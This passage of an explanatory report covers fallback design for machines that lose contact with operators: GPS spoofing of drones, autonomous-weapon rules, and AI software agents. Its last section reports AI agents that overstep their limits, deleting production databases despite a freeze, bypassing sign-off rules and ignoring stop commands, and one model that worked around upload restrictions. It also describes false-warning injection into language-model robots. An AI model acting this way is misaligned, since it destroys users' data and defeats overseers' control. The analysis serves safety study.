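2. They sent false satellite signals that made a place in Iran look like its home base in Afghanistan.
3. The drone landed there by itself. The ground was a few metres higher or lower than at the base, which damaged its underside.

American officials blamed a malfunction. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by Good Morning America said there was no sign of "hostile activity of any kind". According to SecurityWeek, the US Air Force said it knew the cause and that Iran's military had nothing to do with it. But Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) noted that although officials had no evidence of hacking, it was unclear how they would know if there had been any.

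Much depends on the drone's fallback. A defence analyst quoted by Dawn (2011) said it would fly back to its base if it lost its link. Officials took its failure to return as a sign of a malfunction, but this is weak evidence because a drone with a false position would also fail to return. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) instead describes a fallback in which the drone circles until the link returns or the fuel runs out. In that case, false signals might have moved the circle, but they don't explain a landing with so little damage.

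Officials argued that Iran was unlikely to have jammed the controls because the link was highly encrypted and went directly to a satellite. Encryption prevents an attacker from forging commands, but a jammer only has to drown out the real ones. The direct satellite link is a better argument against jamming, since a jammer on the ground has trouble reaching an antenna that points upwards. Military GPS signals are also encrypted, which makes them harder to fake than the civilian signals in the KAIST tests, but a former US Navy specialist told The Christian Science Monitor that even military GPS was "very susceptible" to manipulation.

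Fox News reported a third possibility, that the operator landed the drone by mistake. A CIA review could not reproduce the malfunction, and investigators thought one of the drone's three data streams had sent the operator bad information.

Each government had a reason to promote its own version, and outsiders can't tell which is right without the flight data. The engineer's account is possible if the drone was programmed to land at its base, but much less convincing if it was programmed to circle.

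### Wearing out the people who answer

This aim has the least evidence behind it. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, simulated a household robot run by a language model that receives a transcript of what the robot's microphone picks up. They added short false safety warnings to the transcript. With the five most effective phrases and a prompt that told the model to trust what it heard, the robot stopped in an average of 68% of trials across four models from Google, OpenAI and two Chinese developers.

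Sometimes the robot called a human instead of stopping. The paper warns that people who get many false calls will learn to ignore them. This is plausible, but the experiment had no human operators, so it doesn't show how quickly that would happen.

Suppose a control room gets ten genuine emergency alerts a day, and each alert takes three minutes to check. An opponent who adds 190 false alerts raises the daily work from half an hour to ten hours, and only one alert in 20 is real. If the staff cut each check to 15 seconds, they will keep up but probably miss some of the real alerts.

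An attacker can also pick a day when the staff are already busy. The 12 remote assistants in the robotaxi example could handle 440 extra questions an hour on a normal day, but none during the blackout.

### What the defences cost

Authentication keeps out fake commands and heartbeats, but it can't prevent jamming, because jamming leaves no message to check. Strict checks can also block real warnings. A robot that obeys only voices it can verify will ignore a visitor who shouts that a child is behind it. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking the voice before the words reach the language model, because the model can't verify a speaker from a transcript, but they did not test this.

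One prompt meant to make the models more suspicious told them to treat all audio as unreliable. It cut the average rate of stops from 68% to 12%, but the models' rate of response to genuine hazards fell below 7%. One model also kept pausing to acknowledge the warnings it was ignoring, so the attack still disrupted 98% of its trials.

A machine with several independent ways of navigating can detect a false position by comparing them. ASSURE's *Mitigating GPS and ADS-B Risks for UAS* (2023), a university report for the US aviation regulator, examines three supplements to satellite navigation: signals from mobile phone masts, a camera that tracks movement over the ground, and the Earth's magnetic field. Each has weaknesses; for instance, phone signals can be patchy, and a camera is of little use in the dark.

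The comparison also needs a threshold. Suppose that the two positions normally differ by a random error with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and that the drone makes 60 independent checks an hour:

| Difference that raises the alarm | False alarms | False shift that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | About 6 an hour | Up to about 5 m |
| 10 m | One in 19 hours | Up to about 10 m |
| 15 m | One in about 29,000 hours | Up to about 15 m |

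Many real defences make a similar compromise. According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, most ignore false shifts of up to about 10 metres because these look like normal GPS error. This is often good enough for a drone flying alone, but in a swarm, where each drone adjusts to its neighbours, a small shift can cause a collision.

The unnoticed shift stays this small only if the second method measures position independently. Motion sensors add up movements, so their error grows during the flight and the tolerance has to grow with it. An attacker can exploit this by moving the false position slowly. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* warns that monitors with fixed thresholds can miss such gradual changes.

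Triggering a fallback as soon as the alarm goes off doesn't solve the problem either. Noh and colleagues point out that satellite signals reflect off tall buildings, so a drone with a strict alarm would keep interrupting its work in a city even if nobody was attacking it.

A spoofer cannot steer a drone through false satellite signals if its fallback doesn't use them. Rigoni, Scremin and Conti (2024), in *Towards a Self-rescuing System for UAVs Under GNSS Attack*, propose a fallback that flies a drone back to its take-off point without satellite navigation. They report that it returns consistently even in wind, which is the main difficulty. An uncorrected drift of 2 metres per second would carry a drone 600 metres off course in five minutes. A false alarm is therefore harmful, because the drone replaces a good position estimate with a worse one. The fallback also never starts if the system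 fails to detect the spoofing.

Designers can also limit the effect of a single, easily produced trigger. Ganiuly and colleagues required an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the car could brake hard, which cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. This rule also delays the reaction to real obstacles. At ten frames a second, the third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 30 m/s travels 6 metres in that time. To handle the opposite problem, real vehicles briefly vanishing from the sensor data, the car slowed down whenever detections became unstable. The collision rate in those highway runs fell from 27.3% to 9.4%, while trips took 6.8% longer.

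Requiring several warnings works only if they come from independent sources. Steinberg and Gal found that two different false warnings stopped the robots more often than one repeated warning, apparently because the models treated them as separate evidence even though both came through the same microphone. A camera or a temperature sensor would be a better second source, although there are some real hazards that neither can detect.

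For a robotaxi, the best limit may be on how long a stranger can keep it stopped. After someone removes a cone, a remote assistant could check the cameras and let the car continue without waiting for a technician. This would save most of the company's effort, but the assistant might miss something that a person at the scene would notice. Driving on too soon can cause serious harm, as it did when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian three months after the cone protests. An assistant should therefore release the car only if the cameras show the area around it clearly and the car has recorded no impact. Otherwise, the company still has to send someone.

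## Weapons that lose their communications link

A robotaxi that stops for a traffic cone blocks a street until someone frees it. An armed drone that abandons its mission when an enemy jams its link may crash, leave the soldiers it was supporting without cover, or land where the enemy can study it, as Iran did with the RQ-170. If it continues its mission, it may kill the wrong people, and nobody can call it back. It could also widen a war by hitting the forces of a country that wasn't fighting.

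Weapons are the hardest test of the two rules, asking for help and falling back to a safe mode. Communications links usually fail by accident, but in a war the opponent cuts them deliberately, when help matters most. Designers therefore have to assume that requests for help will go unanswered. The outcome then depends almost entirely on the fallback, and neither stopping nor continuing is clearly safe.

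### The 2012 rule on lost communications

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. It classifies weapons by who picks the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by its operator is semi-autonomous. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

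The directive's first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon must not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

Suppose an operator selects a truck as a target and a jammer then cuts the drone's link. The 2012 rule doesn't require the drone to abort, so it may still attack that truck. But the drone may not add targets after losing contact, so it may not attack a second truck that pulls up alongside, even if its software classifies both as enemy vehicles.

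The 2012 text also allowed exceptions to the rule. Weapons that complied could go through the ordinary procurement process. Those that didn't, such as a drone that chose its own targets when jammed, needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense could waive this requirement in an urgent case.

### What changed in 2023

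The rule on lost communications is missing from the current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Several other changes also affect what a weapon may do without contact:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not choose new targets | No specific rule |
| What testing and training must achieve | They "will ensure" that weapons behave as required | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do |
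| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to the limits | End the attack or "seek" operator input before continuing | End the attack or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| Waiver of the senior review in urgent cases | Possible, except for the legal review | Possible, with no exception in the same paragraph, although legal reviews remain compulsory elsewhere in the text |

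Removing the rule on lost communications probably matters less than it first appears. In the 2023 version, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it has no mode intended to work autonomously. A drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed would have such a mode, so senior officials would still have to approve it. But engineers no longer have a plain instruction about what to build. The new test also depends on what the designers intended, so a drone that picks new targets after losing its link could avoid review if its designers never considered that case.

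"Sufficient confidence" is softer than "ensure" but more realistic, because testing can't ensure that a weapon never makes a mistake. Even 300 test flights without a wrong attack show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. But the directive doesn't define "sufficient". It makes one official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but sets none itself, so two reviewers could reach opposite decisions from the same 300 flights.

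Replacing "seek" with "obtain" makes the rule stricter. A weapon that only had to seek input could arguably send a question over a jammed channel, wait a moment and continue. The new wording requires an answer and makes the weapon end the attack if none comes, which nearly combines the help rule and the fallback rule.

However, the sentence applies only when a weapon can't complete its attack within its limits. A drone that loses contact but is still inside its assigned area and time window can continue. It also needs an accurate position. If the opponent is jamming the link and sending false satellite positions, the drone may leave its area without detecting it.

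Both versions of the directive list communications problems as a possible cause of failure. The Federation of American Scientists quoted "communications degradation" from the 2012 list, and the 2023 list also includes it, along with jamming and spoofing. The 2023 text explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. This does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", so a weapon that always aborts when jammed would go further than the directive requires.

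The directive leaves a gap for supervised defensive weapons, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Many of them are exempt from the senior review because an operator can step in. By definition, the operator must be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails, and a broken link counts as a failure. This is easy when the gun and the operator are on the same ship. But the 2023 exemption also covers networked weapons located away from the operator, who can't stop them through a dead link. Such a weapon can meet the definition only if it stops by itself or has a second link, and the directive doesn't explicitly require either.

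The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might satisfy by deciding when and where to launch an autonomous weapon. Officials and journalists often summarise this loosely as a promise to keep a human "in the loop", as does a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No report shows that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, but according to Just Security the Pentagon has not directly ruled it out.

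### The 2026 review

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. By early December there was no public report of a new version. The Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it, but for now outsiders can assess only the 2023 text.

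Two of the memorandum's requirements conflict when a weapon loses its link. The first is that military AI be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The second is that no adversary be able to disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend. A drone that shuts down when jammed meets the first requirement but gives the adversary a way to disable it. If the drone keeps fighting instead, its operators can't monitor or correct it while the link is down. The people rewriting the directive will have to decide which requirement takes priority or find a compromise.

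A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a hasty rewrite, including friendly fire and harm to civilians (Gallego, 2026). He also worried that an ally might respond to an accident by closing its bases or airspace to US forces, which would give an adversary a reason to provoke one. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this and requested answers by 26 June. If he is right, an opponent who jams a weapon's link may gain more when the weapon carries on and hits the wrong target than when it stops.

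A draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, and "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". These would help if a weapon misbehaved while its link worked, but manual control is impossible without a link, and the summary mentions no requirement for that case. The bill would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could eventually show how weapons behave when jammed. Much of the testing would go to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

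The wording may also matter less than whether anyone follows it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report in which a congressional watchdog found that military AI projects didn't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The number of weapons affected is likely to grow. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin initial operations.

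### The case for a mandatory fallback

A government could require every weapon that loses contact to enter a fallback chosen in advance. The argument for this has three premises:

1. When a weapon is out of contact, nobody can correct its errors.
2. Some of those errors are very grave.
3. Designers can give the weapon a default action that is safe.

If all three are true, the weapon should take the default action whenever its link fails. Each of them has a serious objection.

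**Nobody can correct a weapon's errors once it loses its link.** Targets can change between launch and impact. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it's unclear whether the drones are still allowed to hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Without a working link, the drones can't request clarification from an operator and have to guess.

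People can still make bad decisions when the link works. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which Ramos commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers. His snipers and machine-gunners both reported enemy movement, intercepted radio messages supported their reports, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. His radios worked throughout. He also remembers a panicked radio call about the mistake. A call like that can at least prevent a second volley, but a weapon whose link is jammed can't receive it.

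The stronger objection to a mandatory fallback is that an opponent who knows every drone abandons its attack when it loses its link can protect a whole area with a few jamming transmitters. As an invented example, suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions, each at a target that an operator has chosen. During the flight, 3% of the targets become wrong to attack, for example because civilians arrive. Operators with a working link cancel 80% of those attacks and never cancel a correct one. The opponent jams 600 of the munitions.

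| What a jammed munition does | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on to its chosen target | 970 | 20 |
| Aborts at once | 388 | 2 |
| Carries on for a few minutes, then aborts | 685 | 5 |

The last row assumes that half of the jammed munitions reach their targets within the time limit, and that only 1% of those targets have become wrong by then. Aborting at once prevents 18 wrong strikes but gives up 582 correct ones, which few commanders would accept. The time limit keeps about 70% of the correct strikes and prevents about three quarters of the wrong ones. The exact figures depend on the assumptions. A short time limit will generally do well, though, because targets that a human has just checked are the least likely to have changed.

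None of these munitions picks a new target after losing its link. One that did would make jamming less attractive, because cutting the link would release the weapon from human control. Fail-deadly systems deter attack in the same way, and both can be triggered by accident. A hill or a broken antenna may cut the link when there is no opponent to deter. Civilians nearby would be at risk whether the link was jammed or failed by accident.

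A wrong strike can kill civilians or friendly troops, or draw another country into the war. Software can also repeat one error across many weapons. A tired gunner may misjudge one vehicle, but if 200 drones share a program that mistakes a type of farm machine for a rocket launcher, all 200 may make that mistake in the same afternoon. The same jamming that started the autonomous attacks would also keep anyone from stopping them.

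Defenders of autonomy reply that losing a war is also grave, and that rivals will not follow the rule. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Russia as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that Western armies accept. It argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates.

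The warning about falling behind is fair, but it is a weaker argument against a strict fallback than it seems. CSIS wants the US military to start experimenting in its own training and exercises, where it controls the surroundings. An army can do that and still keep a strict fallback for combat. It also has selfish reasons to keep one, since its own soldiers and allies are often closest to its weapons. The objection would be much stronger if armies using weapons that choose their own targets won battles under jamming that they would have lost with other weapons. In that case, a fallback rule that only one side followed might not last long.

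The weakest premise is that a safe default exists. A ground robot can stop and switch off its weapon, and a large drone can fly home if it can still navigate. But a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, may have no landing gear and too little energy to return. If it dives, it may explode where it falls. If it disarms itself first, it leaves explosives on the ground where a child could find them. If it self-destructs in the air, it scatters debris over anyone below.

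The usual answer is that the default only has to be better than the alternative. Before launch, the operator could choose an empty field or a stretch of water for the munition to crash in. An explosion there would probably do much less harm than an attack on a target nobody has checked. If no such place is within reach, that is a reason to use a different weapon.

For some weapons, though, stopping is the worst option, so a single default for every weapon would be a mistake. If a ship's defensive gun shuts down while missiles are approaching, the crew may die. The gun also fires over open water, where there are few civilians to mistake for a target. Ramos, who opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

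The premises better support a narrower rule than an immediate abort. A weapon that loses contact while attacking on land could finish an attack on a target that a human had selected, within a set time and area, and would then have to revert to its default action. It could never choose a new target. This rule combines the 2012 rule on lost communications with the wider limits and the word "obtain" from 2023. It would still allow some wrong strikes, but it would remove much of the incentive to jam communications.

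### What the war in Ukraine shows

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the largest test so far of weapons whose communications links are under constant attack. According to CSIS, drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month. Most depend on a continuous link to a pilot. When jamming, terrain or distance breaks that link, most fall or drift off course. This wastes the drone and was not designed as a safe fallback.

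Operators are scarce as well. A typical strike with one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera, takes three to six people. They include the pilot, someone who watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack. Even if a request for help gets through, the people needed to answer it are already busy.

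Both armies have looked for ways to avoid depending on a radio link:

- Fibre-optic links: the drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. A radio jammer has no effect on the fibre, so the pilot stays in control. But the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, and the drone then needs a fallback after all.
- Onboard guidance: the pilot selects a target, and software steers the drone to it if the link fails. Navigation aids and automatic target recognition are already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS.
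- Targets programmed before launch: CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities in October 2025, against 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. The basic Shahed flies to stored coordinates, so jamming a control link doesn't stop it. It can't notice that its target has changed, and nobody can tell it.

Fibre-optic links are the best of these for control because they keep the human in contact instead of replacing the human's judgment. Onboard guidance can also be compatible with a strict rule if the drone is on its own only briefly. A drone flying at 30 m/s that loses its link 600 metres from the target needs 20 seconds to get there. The scene can change in that time, but much less than in the 20 minutes of the tank example. According to Just Security, pilots controlled earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 for most of the flight, and the munition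 could pursue a selected target without a data link.

In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, small drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could correct their course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with their own cameras, and explode on impact. The 2012 American rule would arguably have allowed this, since humans had chosen the groups. How much is left to the software, however, depends on the group. A drone choosing among ten bombers on a military airfield is making a much smaller decision than one choosing among "vehicles on this road".

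It is uncertain whether anyone in the war in Ukraine has fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without a radio link, and Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded an autonomous drone that does everything from start to finish, but later writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A 2021 UN report described an earlier case in Libya, in which Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating forces without a data connection. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

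The war is strong evidence that an army can't let its drones fail whenever the enemy jams them, but much weaker evidence that weapons need to choose new targets when they lose contact. Much of the adaptation so far keeps a human in contact for longer or lets the drone finish an attack that a human has started. CSIS expects full autonomy to become necessary as drones come to outnumber operators. That may well happen, but the forecast is as much about staffing as about jamming. CSIS also gives no figures on how often the more autonomous drones hit the wrong target.

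### Recall, self-deactivation and asking first

Another approach is to protect the link used to recall a weapon. In 2019 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues proposed that militaries should keep autonomous weapons recallable and not jam each other's recall links. This could benefit both sides, since both want a patrol drone called back if it malfunctions during a tense standoff.

A jammer usually can't distinguish a recall order from an order to attack, so an army that left its enemy's link open would let both through. A separate recall channel would help if it could carry only a single authenticated message that ends the mission, but each side might still suspect the other of hiding something in it. The proposal therefore looks more realistic for a crisis between countries that want to avoid war than for a war already under way.

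A recall order is also just an off switch that needs a working radio. The drone at Goodwood kept flying when its off switch failed. Designers could instead give the weapon permission to attack that expires after, say, five minutes unless a heartbeat signal renews it. Losing the link would then end the attack without any order. But an enemy could again stop the attack with a cheap jammer, and setting the expiry time involves the same compromise between wrong strikes and lost missions as in the table.

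Self-deactivation, which has come up in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, makes a weapon harmless after a set time and needs no communications link. Shortening that time greatly reduces the area the weapon can reach, because the area grows with the square of the flying time. A munition that flies at 100 km/h for 40 minutes could end up anywhere within 67 km, an area of about 14,000 square kilometres. If it deactivates after 10 minutes, the area is about 870 square kilometres, a sixteenth as large. A commander is much more likely to know who is inside the smaller area.

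If the mechanism fails in 1% of cases, an army that launches 10,000 such munitions leaves up to 100 of them live. This risk is a reason to test the mechanism thoroughly and to keep it separate from the main computer, like the hard-wired timers on NEAR. A deactivated munition still contains explosives, and someone has to clear it.

The talks have made slow progress. Government experts have met for about a decade, and in 2023 the United Nations called for a binding treaty on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that the main goals remained unmet, partly because countries disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. A requirement to self-deactivate could avoid some of that argument because it can apply to any munition that flies without contact, however it is classified.

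A help request can still be useful if the weapon has something safe to do while it waits. Suppose a ground robot must ask a human before it exceeds mission limits that its commander set in advance. The robot can work within those limits without a link, and if nobody answers its request, it stays inside them. Jamming can then keep the robot from getting permission to go further, but it can't stop the approved mission or cause the robot to exceed its limits.

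This suits a ground robot better than a munition in flight, because the robot can stop while it waits for an answer. How well it works also depends on how the commander draws the limits. If they are so narrow that the robot has to ask every few minutes, a jammer will stop it almost as effectively as it would under an immediate-abort rule. But a commander who sets them so wide that the robot never needs to ask has approved attacks on targets that no human has looked at.

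## AI software agents that get no answer

An AI software agent is a language model, the type of program behind chatbots, connected to tools for running commands, editing files or operating websites. The model writes an instruction, the computer carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next instruction. If this loop stops, the agent does nothing more. It can stay stopped in the middle of a task for weeks, whereas a munition that loses its link has to come down somewhere. AI software agents should therefore be the easiest machines to give a fallback.

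Other people are usually relying on whatever the agent was changing, so half-finished work can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. The agent may also not notice a mistake, because a delete command returns the same message whether it deletes the right files or the wrong ones.

### A safe state for a software agent

A software agent is in a safe state if it meets four conditions:

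1. It has no open transaction. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either all together or not at all. While one is open, the database may lock the records involved so that nobody else can change them.
2. It has saved its progress where a human, or a fresh copy of the agent, can find it.
3. Its access rights no longer work. An idle agent with a valid password could resume by mistake, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input.
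4. A human knows that the work has stopped, and why.

The order matters, because an agent that loses its password first can no longer close its transaction.

Suppose an online shop has an agent move 100,000 customer records to a new database in batches of 1,000. For each batch, the agent locks the old records, copies them to the new database and checks the copies. It then switches the website to the new copies and releases the lock. Each finished batch is a checkpoint, a known good state the agent can return to.

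At 6 p.m. on a Friday, after 50 batches, the agent finds that 400 records in batch 51 have no country, a field the new database requires. It could enter the shop's home country for all of them, but it needs approval to change customer data. The database's owner has gone home until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. The agent has already written the batch's other 600 records in a transaction that is still open.

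| What the agent does | What the owner finds on Monday |
|---|---|
| Fills in the country and continues | If the other batches have the same gap, 20,000 records contain a guess. If one guess in ten is wrong, 2,000 customers have the wrong country, and nothing marks which ones. |
| Waits with the transaction open | 1,000 customers have been unable to change their details for 63 hours. |
| Stops at once | The result depends on the exact moment at which it stopped. |
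| Returns to the last checkpoint | Half of the customers are on each database, and the website works for all of them. |

Stopping at once might do little damage here, since databases usually cancel an open transaction when the connection breaks. Stopping a few seconds later could do more damage, if the new database has saved the batch but the website hasn't switched over. There are then two copies of each record, and cancelling a transaction in one database can't reverse a change that the other has already saved. Customers edit the old copies all weekend, and anyone who resumes from the new ones on Monday loses those edits.

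Returning to a checkpoint is the best choice in this example, but going back too far is harmful. Restoring a full backup from noon, when the job began, would also erase every order placed since then, about 1,800 for a shop that takes 300 an hour. Some jobs have no checkpoint. An agent that has emailed half the customers can't take those emails back, so it needs approval before it sends the first one.

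The agent can return to its checkpoint in seconds, so it should do this before it asks:

1. It cancels the transaction, which releases the locks and leaves batch 51 on the old database.
2. It records which batches it has finished and why it stopped.
3. It sends the owner a question that gives the number of records affected and the possible answers.
4. If there is no reply within 15 minutes, it asks the engineer on call.
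5. After an hour without an answer, a separate program withdraws the agent's passwords and posts a notice that the move has stopped.
6. On Monday the owner answers and grants new access. The agent reads batch 51 again before it continues, because customers may have changed their details in the meantime.

Unlike a hovering drone, which uses up its battery while it waits, this agent can wait as long as necessary. The missing answer delays the move by a weekend but damages no data. The program in step 5 is separate from the agent's own software so that it still works if that software fails, like the hard-wired timers on NEAR. Passwords that expire after an hour unless someone renews them have a similar effect.

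### What went wrong in 695 incidents

Most of the public evidence on how agents fail comes from news reports. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents and found 950 that might involve an agent. They checked each one against its sources and kept 695 in which a deployed agent did harm through its interaction with people. They developed categories from a random sample of 200 incidents, revised the categories in more than 16 rounds, and applied them to all 695.

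The researchers also divided the incidents by autonomy. In 453 incidents it was low, which means that a person was involved in each contribution the agent made. In the other 242 the agent took the lead, and people only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. An incident can show more than one of the 12 failure modes:

| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
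| During the task | Unclear role: people don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance: they can't tell where information comes from | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility: they can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control: they can't easily pause, redirect or restrict it | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation: it goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
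| When something is wrong | Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| | Failed intervention or handover: an attempt to stop the agent doesn't restore human control | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair: people can't undo the action or correct the outcome | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behavioural drift: the agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
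| | Overextended authority: old permissions carry over into new activities | 16 | 28 |
| | Dependency: people come to rely on it too much | 49 | 5 |

All 12 modes occur at both levels. The biggest difference is in how often there was too little time to step in, which happened in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the others. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its volume-level backups in roughly nine seconds. At that speed, a help request is useful only if the agent sends it before the deletion and can't proceed without an answer.

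The counts come from press reports, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from them about how common each failure is. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so newer products, rather than greater autonomy, may explain some of the contrast. The list of failure modes is more reliable than the counts. The researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed about 230 in total. But all 23 fitted the existing modes.

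Their main conclusion is that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the agent is deployed, not only on the model. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the same agent had only been able to report what it found, he would have received a list. The argument is convincing for cases like this, but news reports can't test it properly because they don't compare the same model on the same task in two different setups. Wang and colleagues propose evaluations that make this comparison.

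### What approval steps miss

Many companies make their agents ask for approval before risky actions. According to Wang and colleagues, such a step can fail in four ways:

- The agent skips it. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent ignored a comparable restriction, an explicit freeze on all changes, and deleted a company founder's production database.
- The step is missing for the one action that matters. An agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked like routine administration, and nothing required it to ask first.
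- The agent inherits the approver's authority. Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must sign off on changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.
- People approve without looking, which becomes more likely when reviewers are overloaded.

A company can prevent much of this by enforcing approval through access rights. The database can block a change until the owner issues a one-time permission, so the change doesn't happen if nobody replies. If the only barrier is a sentence in the agent's instructions, what happens without a reply depends on the model. In the shop example, the agent's password should let it add new records but not alter customers' details. The agent also shouldn't work under the owner's account, because it could then approve its own request.

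A stop button for an agent should cut off the program directly instead of adding another message for the model to interpret. A safety researcher at Meta watched an agent start to delete her email inbox and repeatedly sent it stop commands from her phone, which had no effect. By the time she got to her computer and ended the process there, she had permanently lost more than 200 emails.

An agent also has to ask fewer questions if its actions can be reversed. Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache, using a command that bypassed the recycle bin. If an agent can only move files to a holding folder, which a separate program empties after 30 days, people can restore files deleted by mistake, and few deletions need approval. Designers have to set this up before the agent starts deleting files.

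Approving one action at a time has another weakness in long jobs. OpenAI says its newer models may work alone for hours, days or even weeks, and that checking single actions is then not enough to tell what the whole series will lead to. One model spent an hour finding a way around restrictions that blocked an upload, whereas earlier models had given up. An agent this persistent may also try to get around a missing approval.

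### Teaching an agent when to ask

Designers can't place an approval step before every problem, so it would help if agents could recognise problems themselves. In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to do this while using screenshots to operate phones, tablets, computers and websites. They collected 622 screenshots, about 60% of which showed one of four kinds of problem: an anomaly such as a lost connection, a sensitive action such as sharing the user's location, missing information, or several plausible choices. Annotators supplied the right action for each screenshot and, where there was a problem, the question to ask and a human answer.

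Existing models identified the type of situation correctly in only 47 to 61% of cases. The researchers trained their agent on two tasks for each screenshot. It first had to name the situation and write a question if one was necessary, and then choose the right action with the help of the answer. A final round of training rewarded it for getting both right. One version of the agent identified 80% of situations correctly. The larger of the final versions chose the right action much more often than the strongest existing model:

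| Situation | Strongest existing model | VeriOS agent |
|---|---|---|
| Several plausible choices | 17% | 48% |
| Missing information | 21% | 73% |
| Anomaly | 50% | 84% |
| Sensitive action | 78% | 94% |
| Normal | 72% | 70% |
| All | 54% | 74% |

Part of the gain probably comes from the answers, which the existing models apparently didn't get. The percentages suggest a test set of only 187 screenshots, 14 of them with missing information, so the missing-information row is a rough estimate. Still, training helped in all four kinds of trouble and barely hurt performance in normal situations.

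Steps that need a question are far rarer in ordinary work than in this test, which makes needless questions a bigger problem. Suppose that 2% of an agent's steps need a question, and that the agent asks on 80% of those and 10% of the rest. In 1,000 steps it asks 16 useful questions and 98 needless ones. A person who gets about six needless questions for every useful one will soon approve them without reading. The 80% accuracy that Wu and colleagues report counts missed and needless questions together, so it doesn't show how often their agent asks needlessly.

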